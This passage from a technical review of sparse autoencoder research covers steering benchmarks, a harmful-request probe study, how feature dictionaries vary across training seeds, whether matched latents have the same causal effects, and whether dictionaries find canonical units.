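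Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, corrected the descriptions instead. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma-2-9B and matched latents to users' tags for the posts, such as "baseball". For each forum they kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters, and they tuned each latent's steering strength over 20 values. On several forums the SAEs came close to the LoRA result, though prompting remained better. A set of 100 random latents with their original descriptions scored about as poorly as in AxBench.

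Part of this gain comes from easier concepts, because prompting also did better with the new labels. But on the concept rating alone, the gap between SAEs and prompting nearly closed. Easier concepts do not obviously explain that, so better labels seem to matter too.

Jørgensen and Hansen's results complicate the explanation based on input and output roles. Removing the output-score filter made little difference, so latents chosen only for being active on the right posts still steered well. Also, one of their two layers, layer 17 of 42, is in the first half of the model, where Arad and colleagues found mostly input latents.

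They also found that sparser SAEs steered little better than denser ones, and they present this as a contrast with Wang and colleagues. The two findings are compatible, because Wang and colleagues found that interpretability is a better predictor of steering at low L0, which can be true even if steering itself is no better there.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a test on a task with practical value: recognising users who want help with something harmful. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. The test prompts also used different jailbreaks, meaning text added to a request to get round a model's safety training. The team expected SAEs to do better on the new prompts because a classifier with only a few meaningful latents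 should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

An ordinary linear probe on the activations generalized better than the SAE classifiers, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Classifiers that used one SAE latent did clearly worse. Those that used about 20 fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but transferred less well to the new ones. Further training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

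Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction, so that the number of latents no longer mattered. Using the reconstruction lowered AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar held-out prompts, but by 0.048 on the new prompts, or 0.039 after training on chat data. The SAE had discarded information that a probe needed to generalise, and neither explained variance nor a test on familiar data would have revealed the loss.

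The SAEs did help the team find flaws in the datasets. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and similar accidental differences before training the final classifiers. The SAEs therefore contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect result, although the team thinks other methods could have found the same flaws.

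This experience and negative results elsewhere, including AxBench, led the team to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They still expected SAEs to be helpful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the test does not measure how well an SAE has decomposed activations. Even with a perfect dictionary, a classifier restricted to a few latents might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. On this view, the experiment refutes an assumption about sparse classifiers. A team member replied that a small deficit would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap implies the SAE lacks the right concept, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAE failed to learn it. Smith and colleagues themselves came to doubt that an ideal SAE would necessarily outperform an ordinary probe. The result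 is therefore strong evidence about which tool to use for this task, but weaker evidence about dictionary quality.

The same post explains why average interpretability can be a poor guide to usefulness. A dictionary could have 2,304 uninterpretable latents that do all the reconstruction and 14,000 others that each recognise one rare pair of words. About 86% of its latents would be easy to describe, but those latents would explain almost nothing about a typical activation. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it is active. In their comparison of architectures, the ordinary average showed no clear trend with L0, while the weighted average fell as L0 rose for nearly all SAEs.

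### When lower reconstruction error does not help

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that SAEs with equal reconstruction error can differ in usefulness, even in two dimensions. For the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), suppose one SAE returns (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another returns (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and an L0 of 1. But a task that reads the first coordinate works perfectly only with the second SAE, and the reverse is true for a task that reads the second coordinate.

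In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng (2026) trained 60 SAEs on the same ImageNet pictures, using activations from five pretrained vision models (backbones) of the same type and size. They scored each SAE on seven metrics. Across backbones, lower reconstruction error tended to go with better preservation of task performance (rank correlation −0.70).

Gohil and colleagues call the negative correlation between error and preservation a divergence, so they presumably orient both scores so that higher means better. If so, the backbones whose SAEs reconstruct best would tend to be those whose SAEs preserve task performance worst. Taken literally, the correlation would instead be reassuring, because SAEs with less error would preserve more.

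If the correlation was computed from five backbone averages, two unrelated rankings would give a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 23% of the time. The correlation is also between backbones, but someone choosing among SAEs for a single model needs to know the correlation within that model. That could be different or even have the opposite sign, as in Simpson's paradox.

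The evidence that the backbone strongly influences scores is firmer. The backbone accounts for more than 90% of the variance on three metrics and more than 60% on five of the seven, while the SAEs' own hyperparameters dominate only reconstruction error. SAEs for one backbone, a masked autoencoder, had latents with no more spatial structure than chance, whatever the settings. A high score may therefore reflect the model under study more than the SAE. Gohil and colleagues also found that monosemanticity, the consistency of what each latent responds to, did not predict performance on fine-grained classification. For example, a latent that responds consistently to feathers does not help distinguish two bird species.

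### Which uses each score predicts

The agreement between a score and a use is best when both depend on the same part of the dictionary.

| Score | Use it is suited to predict | Use for which it is a poor guide |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, loss recovered | Keeping the model's average behaviour intact | Tasks that depend on a small part of the activation, especially on new kinds of data |
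| Automated interpretability | Reading latents and exploring a dataset | Steering, especially at high L0 |
| Detection or probing accuracy | Recognising the same concept in similar data | Steering; recognition in unfamiliar data |
| Effect of a latent on the output | Steering with that latent | Explaining what activates the latent |

Even a suitable score only ranks SAEs against each other. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) reviews 138 studies and finds that conclusions about usefulness also depend on the objective, the baseline and the labels available. In one benchmark it cites, researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B toward a chosen output language. A difference-in-means direction scored 84.5 in the raw activations and 42.3 in SAE latents. The two used different layers, which may explain part of the gap. In another study from 2026,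 removing language-related latents improved search across languages, where the language of a text is a distraction.

Some of the newer successes also depend on conditions that a user may not have. One method fixes errors caused by irrelevant documents, but it uses the correct answer to choose its edits. In a study of sentiment classification with Gemma-2-2B, F1 rose by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another.

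Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with an ordinary probe when the concept to detect is known. For controlling a model's output, they recommend trying directions computed directly from activations before using an SAE. They see a stronger case for SAEs when researchers do not yet know what to look for, or want to reuse one set of latents for many questions.

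## How much of a dictionary changes with the random seed, and which training choices alter that?

Reusing one set of latents for many questions makes sense only if another training run would have found much the same latents. Researchers test this by training the same design with several seeds and comparing the dictionaries. Benchmark scores can't replace this comparison because they also vary with the seed, and two dictionaries with equal scores can contain different latents.

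### How researchers match latents across runs

Latents have no natural order, so latent 17 in one dictionary has no special relation to latent 17 in another. Researchers usually match latents across dictionaries by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and count two latents as the same feature if the similarity is at least 0.7.

A cosine similarity of 0.7 is far above chance. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to any given direction has a similarity of only about 0.14. But 0.7 still allows an angle of about 46 degrees, so two "matching" latents can differ considerably.

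Two methods are commonly used to choose a latent's counterpart in the other dictionary. The nearest-neighbour rule picks the most similar latent, even if that latent is also the counterpart of others. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs latents one-to-one, as the MCC score does. Suppose one run learns (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and another learns (0.96, 0.28) and (0, 1). Both latents of the first run have (0.96, 0.28) as their nearest neighbour, with similarities of 0.96 and 0.94, so both count as shared. The Hungarian algorithm pairs (1, 0) with (0.96, 0.28) and (0.8, 0.6) with (0, 1). The second pair has a similarity of 0.6, so only half of the latents count as shared.

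In real dictionaries the choice between these two rules makes little difference. Requiring the encoder to match too can matter much more. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied both standards to SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. In one set-up, 48% of latents had a counterpart with a similar decoder direction, but only 1.7% had the same counterpart for both encoder and decoder with both similarities above 0.7.

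### Why one study finds 30% agreement and another 75%

Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the stricter standard in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%.

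They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of an average SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in another run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Some latents must therefore be much more likely to recur than others.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated this probability for each feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the middle of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They took one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its features in the other N = 95:

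p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a latent whose similarity to feature i is at least 0.7) / N

A feature with a counterpart in 76 of the 95 SAEs has a reappearance probability of 0.8. The mean probability over all features was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. By this definition, 52% of features were stable, 10% were unstable, and 38% were in between.

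The mean of 0.75 is directly comparable with the figures of 42% and 30%, because the average probability that a feature reappears is the expected share of features found in any one other run. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, which is the easier standard to meet. Their dictionaries were half as wide as those on Pythia-160M and an eighth as wide as those on Llama. The studies also used different base models and examined different parts of them.

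Width probably contributes to seed dependence, since Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds fell as they widened their Pythia dictionaries. But widening doesn't always make dictionaries less stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues went from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% on layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% on layer 4 of GPT-2. The Llama SAEs were both wider and trained on a larger model than the others, so their low overlap could be due to width, model size or both.

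All of these runs use the same data order, so the seed changes only the initial weights. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) used the same design in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* and point out that a shared order probably makes dictionaries easier to match. Dictionaries from two laboratories that shuffle their text differently might therefore match less well than these figures suggest.

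### What the unstable features respond to

In the GPT-2 dictionaries, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling. Among features with reasonably accurate automatic descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable feature responded to words starting with "Whit" or "Wal", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish the two kinds with 88% accuracy.

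Unstable features also contributed little to reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues set groups of features to zero, removing four unstable features for every stable one to compensate for the unstable features' lower activity. Removing the unstable features still reduced explained variance and worsened the model's next-token predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

Some features that fail to recur are still easy to interpret. One latent found by Paulo and Belrose responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 for accuracy, but its similarity to its counterpart in the other run was only 0.10. Such a latent may respond to a real pattern that the other run missed, so a feature that fails to recur is not necessarily an artifact.

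Researchers normally need several runs to tell which features are stable, but Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from one. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds and labelled a feature stable if it recurred in both other runs and unstable if it recurred in neither. A classifier using six simple statistics from a single run reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for activation frequency alone. They left out features that recurred in only one of the other two runs, which are probably the hardest to classify.

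The best single predictor of whether a feature recurred was neighbour crowding, its average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. In a crowded region, the wrong neighbour could pass the 0.7 threshold, so they also compared when matched features were active. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so the matched features did respond to the same tokens. Testing whether they also have the same effect on the model would require interventions.

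The classifier could save a lot of training if it works on new models. It was trained on Pythia-70M and did almost as well on two larger Pythia models as classifiers trained on those models' own labels. On GPT-2, its AUROC was 0.41, which is worse than chance, but it rose to 0.77 after the researchers rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's range.

### How a subspace can recur when its directions do not

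A feature that doesn't reappear may still lie in a region of activation space that every run covers. Suppose one run learns the three directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No similarity between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so none of the latents match. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space and differ only in their choice of axes.

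Gerasimov and colleagues used synthetic data to test whether features confined to a low-dimensional subspace could be unstable across seeds. The data had 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane while the other 80 pointed in unrestricted directions. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 unrestricted features almost perfectly every time. Latents for the 20 features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the subspaces they spanned were more similar across seeds than chance would predict.

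A different choice of axes within the plane can't fully explain the low figure. A match at 0.7 allows an angle of 46 degrees to either side, so a handful of latents spread evenly around the plane would match every direction in it. This suggests that the SAEs either used very few latents for the plane or mixed in directions from outside it.

The evidence from GPT-2 points the same way but is weaker. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features accounted for a second run's unstable features almost as well as the second run's own main directions did. But measured by effective rank, the unstable features filled 59 to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. This shared region has about 450 to 500 dimensions, far more than a plane, so knowing it does little to predict which features a new run will find. Gerasimov and colleagues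 present the subspace account as one mechanism that can cause instability and don't claim that it explains every unstable feature.

### Stability separates trained from random models

When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply and most features were unstable, over a wide range of similarity thresholds. As in the earlier tests on random models, many latents still had accurate descriptions.

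At least for GPT-2, the result also counts against the defence that readable latents in random models correctly describe each token's identity. If SAEs recovered the token directions faithfully, those latents should recur across seeds. Latents generally do not, although nobody has checked the single-token ones separately.

### Architecture, sparsity and training length

Stability depends on design choices, as explained variance does. Gerasimov and colleagues compared five architectures on the same GPT-2 layer, each with 16,384 latents. One of them, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k at once.

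| Architecture | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
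| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

At a similar L0, ReLU SAEs were much more stable than TopK SAEs but reconstructed worse. Stability fell as reconstruction improved within both architectures, so it is fairer to compare them at equal explained variance. The ReLU SAE at an L0 of 91 and the TopK SAE at an L0 of 32 explained about the same share of the variance. The ReLU SAE was still more stable (76% versus 62%), but it used nearly three times as many active latents. JumpReLU had a more attractive trade-off, with a third as many unstable features as TopK and only slightly more active latents at an explained variance of 0.902.

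Raising k made TopK SAEs steadily less stable. Paulo and Belrose found this on Pythia-160M, and Lim and colleagues found a much sharper drop on Pythia-70M, where the share of features that recurred in both other runs was 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. Most latents were dead at k = 256, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so k = 256 is hardly sparse, and many different dictionaries can presumably fit the data about equally well.

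More training reduces instability up to a point. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share was still rising slowly at the end. Short runs can therefore make a design look much less stable than it is, but longer runs alone are unlikely to eliminate the instability. Stability also varies by layer. In GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10.

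Contrary to the other studies, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, found that TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent of seven architectures on Pythia-160M, ahead of standard ReLU SAEs. They measured the average similarity of all matched pairs, while the other studies counted the pairs whose similarity was above a threshold. Their ReLU SAEs had many latents that were rarely active, which pulled the average down. They also chose each architecture's settings to maximise consistency, so the SAEs may have differed in sparsity or reconstruction quality. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, note that differences in the number of dead latents may explain part of the conflict, but no study has resolved it.

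### Five ways to make dictionaries agree more

**Weight regularization** takes the least compute of these methods. Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, this raised the share of live latents that met the strict standard for matching from under 2% to about 35%. But it also left about 90% of the latents dead. With k = 40, 1,699 of 16,384 stayed live, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600.

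Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE with 1,700 latents to test this. Their baseline was also unusually unstable. Fewer than 10% of its latents had a counterpart with a similar decoder direction, while Lim and colleagues got 64% on the same layer of the same model with a narrower dictionary and their own training recipe. Better training of an ordinary SAE might therefore achieve some of the improvement.

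**Archetypal SAEs**, described in *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), require each direction to be a weighted average of data points, with positive weights that add up to one. In practice, the points are the centres of clusters in the activations. A relaxed version allows small departures from this rule. On vision models, archetypal SAEs were much more consistent across runs than TopK SAEs, whose average similarity between runs was about 0.5 on one model.

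Brzozowski and Chung traced this advantage to the starting point. Every archetypal run began with the same cluster centres as its dictionary, so the runs agreed perfectly before training started. When they gave archetypal SAEs random starting points on Pythia-160M, the average distance between two runs (one minus the cosine similarity) was still about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs, so the restriction slowed convergence in this test. They distinguish stability, meaning that runs agree at the end of training, from stabilization, meaning that runs that start far apart move toward the same solution. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the dictionary.

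They also found that the similarity measure can exaggerate agreement. If activations have a large mean, all cluster centres point in roughly the same direction. On Pythia-160M, the average similarity between different centres was 0.36, and it fell to 0.002 once they subtracted the mean activation.

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extends the Matryoshka idea by training SAEs to reconstruct activations from the first latent alone, the first two, the first three, and so on, averaging over all these lengths. This should give each latent the same position and direction in every run. On Gemma-2-2B, the order of the latents and the directions of the earliest ones were more consistent than in Matryoshka SAEs. But over all 4,096 latents, the directions were less consistent, and reconstruction was slightly worse. The method may suit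 researchers who care mainly about the most important features.

**Pooling** builds one dictionary from several ordinary runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary on about 2 million tokens. Explained variance was almost the same as for an ordinary SAE. Automated interpretability rose from 0.818 to 0.850, more than evaluation noise would normally produce. The small changes in sparse probing, SCR and TPP were within the noise.

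Pooling needs compute mainly to train the source SAEs, though a modest number of them is enough. It leaves the training objective unchanged. During the brief final training, some features drifted toward directions that recur less often, which suggests such directions help with reconstruction.

**Sparse coding** replaces the encoder. An ordinary encoder calculates all latent values in one step, and these values are often not the best ones for the dictionary. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, a paper from October 2026, instead search for the best values for each activation separately:

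a = argmin over a ≥ 0 of ½‖x − Wa − b‖² + λ‖a‖₁

Here W holds the directions, b is a constant and λ sets the sparsity. The search takes 30 steps, and a few more steps adjust the sizes of the active latents without the L1 penalty, which removes the shrinkage that penalty causes. A separate penalty applies to latents that are active together and point in nearly the same direction.

In tests on two language models and two vision models, the method improved the consistency of directions by 17.6% and of latent values by 35.9% over the average of six SAE architectures. Its gains over the best competitor on each measure were only 1.9% and 13.3%. For the widest dictionaries on Pythia-160M, the method also took about ten times as long per token as TopK to train and 22 times as long to use. Choi and colleagues tested only small models and dictionaries of up to 12,288 latents, so the benefit at larger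 scales is unknown.

In their ablations, removing the penalty on similar directions raised the consistency of directions on one vision model from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were near-duplicates. A dictionary that learns the same easy features many times can look more reproducible than one that learns many different features.

### The case for making consistency a priority

Song and colleagues propose measuring consistency by applying the MCC formula to two learned dictionaries instead of a learned one and the true one. They argue that researchers should report consistency routinely and treat it as an essential test of an SAE, for three practical reasons. First, other researchers cannot reproduce a finding about a latent that exists in only one run. Second, interpreting thousands of latents takes a lot of work, which has to be redone if the next dictionary is different.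 Third, when an SAE's training data are private, recurrence across runs is one of the few signs outsiders have that its features are not accidents of training.

They also argue that consistency is achievable. A theorem from sparse coding shows that, under certain conditions, only one dictionary fits the data, apart from the order and scale of its directions. One condition is that exactly k active latents reconstruct the data without error, which no SAE achieves on a language model. Still, TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached an average similarity of about 0.80 between runs. More similar pairs of matched latents also had more similar descriptions. When a language model rated the descriptions' similarity from 1 to 10, the average was 8.3 for the most similar pairs and 1.7 for the least similar.

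Because dictionaries depend on the seed, Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up activation space, not as a complete list of the features a model uses. Song and colleagues reply that such a division is more useful to science if it is stable. They accept that features from a single run are good enough for exploration, but want claims about causes or safety to be backed by measured consistency across runs.

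A more serious objection is that dictionaries can agree across seeds and still be wrong. Archetypal SAEs show how a shared starting point can produce agreement. In an extreme case, two runs with the same frozen random decoder would agree perfectly. Korznikov and colleagues found that frozen decoders preserve the model's predictions only slightly less well than trained ones.

Runs with different seeds can make the same mistakes because they all minimise the same loss. If merged features give a lower loss, as they do when L0 is too low, all runs may learn similar merged features. In the synthetic test by Wang, Quach and colleagues, ordinary SAEs had an average similarity of 0.57 to each other but only 0.48 to the true features, so different runs must have made some of the same mistakes. This result also contradicts the suggestion by Song and colleagues that consistency between runs is a practical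 lower bound on recovery.

Choosing k by consistency could be risky. In the GPT-2 sweep, stability was highest at the lowest k tested, 32, so a researcher who chose k this way would move toward sparser dictionaries, where merging is most likely. Song and colleagues expect consistency to fall when k is either too small or too large, which would make its peak a good guide, but the sweep showed no drop at the smallest values it tested.

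A correct dictionary can also look inconsistent across runs. When Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 latents for 80 true features, the average similarity to the true features was 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. Training could arrange the spare latents in several equally good ways, and the arrangement differed between runs.

Across many synthetic worlds and methods, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the consistency of directions across runs and their similarity to the true ones. They caution that consistency does not establish that a method has recovered the true directions. Checking consistency is most informative when a latent fails to recur, because a claim that the latent is one of the model's own features then needs other evidence.

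## Do matching features have the same effect, and do they recur in other models?

Most stability figures for dictionaries come from comparing the directions of two latents. But two latents can point the same way and be active on different tokens, in which case removing one changes the model differently from removing the other. A claim that a feature recurs can therefore mean any of four things:

- The same direction recurs if another dictionary has a latent that points nearly the same way.
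- The same firing pattern recurs if another latent is active on the same tokens, with values that rise and fall together.
- The same effect recurs if removing either latent changes the model's output in the same way.
- The same subspace recurs if two groups of latents cover the same region of activation space, even if no single latent in one group matches one in the other.

Within one layer of one model, two latents that agree in both direction and values add the same vectors to the same tokens, so removing either one has the same effect. If they agree only in direction, the effects may differ. Researchers cannot directly compare directions from two different models, because the entries of the models' activation vectors do not correspond. They have to compare firing patterns instead, or first translate one model's activations into the other's.

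### Removing a latent, then removing its match

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) directly compares the effects of matching features. Li used two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn each small patch of an image into a vector (a token) and refine these vectors layer by layer. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds on the same layer, sampled 128 latents from each, and used the Hungarian algorithm to find each latent's match in the other four SAEs, giving 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs.

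For each pair, Li subtracted the latent's contribution (its value times its direction) from every token of the layer, ran the later layers, and recorded the change δ in the encoder's output. Doing the same with the match gives a change δ′. The error is the squared distance between the two changes, relative to the size of the original one:

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

The sums run over 500 images that Li had not used to train the SAEs. The removal "carries over" if ε is at most 0.25. Suppose removing the latent changes the output by (2, 0). If removing its match changes the output by (1, 0), the error is 1/4 = 0.25, which just passes. If removing the match changes the output by (2, 1.2), the error is 1.44/4 = 0.36, which fails because the removal reproduces the whole change but also shifts the second coordinate by 1.2.

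| Setting | Latents | L0 | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Removal carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 79% | 70% |

The fourth column requires both similar encoder weights and similar decoder directions. In these settings, no pair that failed to meet this requirement passed. Among the pairs that met it, 59%, 79% and 89% passed, so even a strict match in weights does not guarantee the same effect. The choice of tolerance matters less than the setting. At layer 6, the share of all pairs that passed rose from 7.5% with a tolerance of 0.1 to 16.3% with 0.5.

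Chance cannot explain the passes. When the second SAE had random, frozen decoder directions, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches among the sampled latents. When the SAEs were trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the real tokens, one pair in 5,120 passed. Li also copied each SAE, keeping every direction but reassigning the encoder weights among the latents. No pair passed, even though the paired directions were identical.

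The differences between settings are harder to interpret. In a preliminary experiment on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 latents, 41% of pairs passed. Halving the width raised the share to 70%, moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12%, and changing the encoder made almost no difference. But Li used the same penalty weight throughout, so sparsity changed as well. The layer 6 SAEs had an L0 of 552, which is hardly sparse for activations with 768 entries, and language-model dictionaries also become less stable at a high L0. The low share at layer 6 may be due to the density of those SAEs and not to the layer.

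A latent might also fail the test because the other SAE splits it into several latents. To check this, Li replaced the single match with a weighted sum of the contributions of all latents in the other SAE, fitted on separate images. This raised the number of passes only slightly, from 304 to 345 at layer 6 and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the narrower layer-11 SAEs, so most failures are not simple splits.

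### A cheaper test at the edited layer

Running the later layers for every pair takes a lot of compute, so Li also tried to predict the outcome from what the two latents add at the edited layer. Applying the same error formula there gives

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of their values across tokens, and r is the overall size of the match's values divided by the overall size of the original's. If the latents are equally strong (r = 1), the error is at most 0.25 only when cρ is at least 0.875. Two latents with c = 0.95 and ρ = 0.90 look very similar on both measures, but their error is 0.29, so they fail the 0.25 limit.

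The formula also shows that meeting the usual matching threshold of c = 0.7 implies little about whether two latents have the same effect. At that threshold, the layer error is at least 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, even if both latents are active on exactly the same tokens. The 75% average reappearance rate that Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2 therefore does not estimate how many latents would have the same effect in another run.

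Predicting a pass whenever the layer error was at most 0.25 was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, about 1%. A rule based only on the cosines of the decoder directions and encoder weights was wrong for 57 to 86. Li devised the layer test after seeing the first results, but it did about as well on a second sample of latents and new images, with 32 to 38 errors. The 1% error rate is less impressive at layer 6, where only 304 pairs pass and the 34 errors equal 11% of that number.

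At layer 6, the layer test took about 0.01 seconds per pair beyond the shared computation, compared with 1.08 seconds for the full test. The layer test can miss differences that arise later in the encoder. One pair had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, and the disagreement persisted on a third set of images. Li suggests screening pairs with the layer test and running the full test on edits whose final effect matters.

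### Can an effect be stable when the latents are not?

In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026) report such a case in small networks trained to solve physical equations, such as the heat equation. For each physical quantity, they removed the latent that tracked it best and measured what fraction of the equation's domain in space and time contained 80% of the resulting change. The average was 32% for SAE latents and 59% for principal components, so the SAE latents had more localised effects.

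The latents themselves barely recurred across SAEs trained with different seeds. Matched latents had an average similarity of 0.33 to 0.37, while the closest of 512 random directions in the same 128 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.27 to any given direction. Patil and colleagues conclude that localisation is a property of the network rather than of any one dictionary.

Their evidence does not quite support this. They measured how stable latents were across SAE seeds, but they measured how stable localisation was across seeds of the physics network, and they used only one SAE per network in the interventions. They also write that localisation varied by less than 0.05 for four of the six equations, but their results table lists standard deviations from 0.11 to 0.33. Repeating the interventions with all three SAEs for each network would test the claim directly.

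Features can also recur without having the expected effect. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for features involved in translation in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and found 22 in each model that appeared in all four of its language settings. In each model, only one of the 22 had clear effects in opposite directions when amplified and when removed. The other 21 had small or inconsistent effects. These features recurred across language settings, not training seeds, but the result is a reason not to treat any kind of recurrence as evidence of a causal role.

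### Do dictionaries of different widths converge on the same units?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that a wider dictionary does not simply keep a narrower one's latents and add any that the narrower one missed, as should happen if a dictionary listed the model's own features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones).

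Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by moving latents between dictionaries of different sizes. In tests on eight GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 latents, adding latents from a wider dictionary to a narrower one usually reduced the narrower one's error if those latents had a similarity below 0.7 to everything already in it. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", while the nearest latents in the 768-latent dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. The narrower dictionary was therefore missing information, not just grouping it more coarsely.

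Other latents in the wider dictionary did resemble ones in the narrower dictionary. Adding these to the narrower dictionary usually increased the error, because it then represented the same information twice, so Leask and colleagues used them to replace their counterparts instead. Some resembled several latents in the narrower dictionary, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

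To test whether such latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a wide dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. It split the direction of an "Einstein" latent into parts for science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width.

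These results mean that making a dictionary wider doesn't solve the problem, because a wider dictionary adds features that narrow ones miss but also combines simpler features. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the width that works best for the task.

The evidence that narrow dictionaries are incomplete is strong but unsurprising, since the narrowest had no more latents than the activations have entries. The evidence against atomic units is weaker. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. A model might also have a genuine Einstein feature that points partly toward "scientist" because the two concepts are related. All the GPT-2 dictionaries also had an L0 of 35 to 44 and a sparsity penalty, which encourages merging features. The results therefore suggest that widening this kind of SAE won't find canonical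 units, but another training objective might. Leask and colleagues say they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

### Do features recur in other language models?

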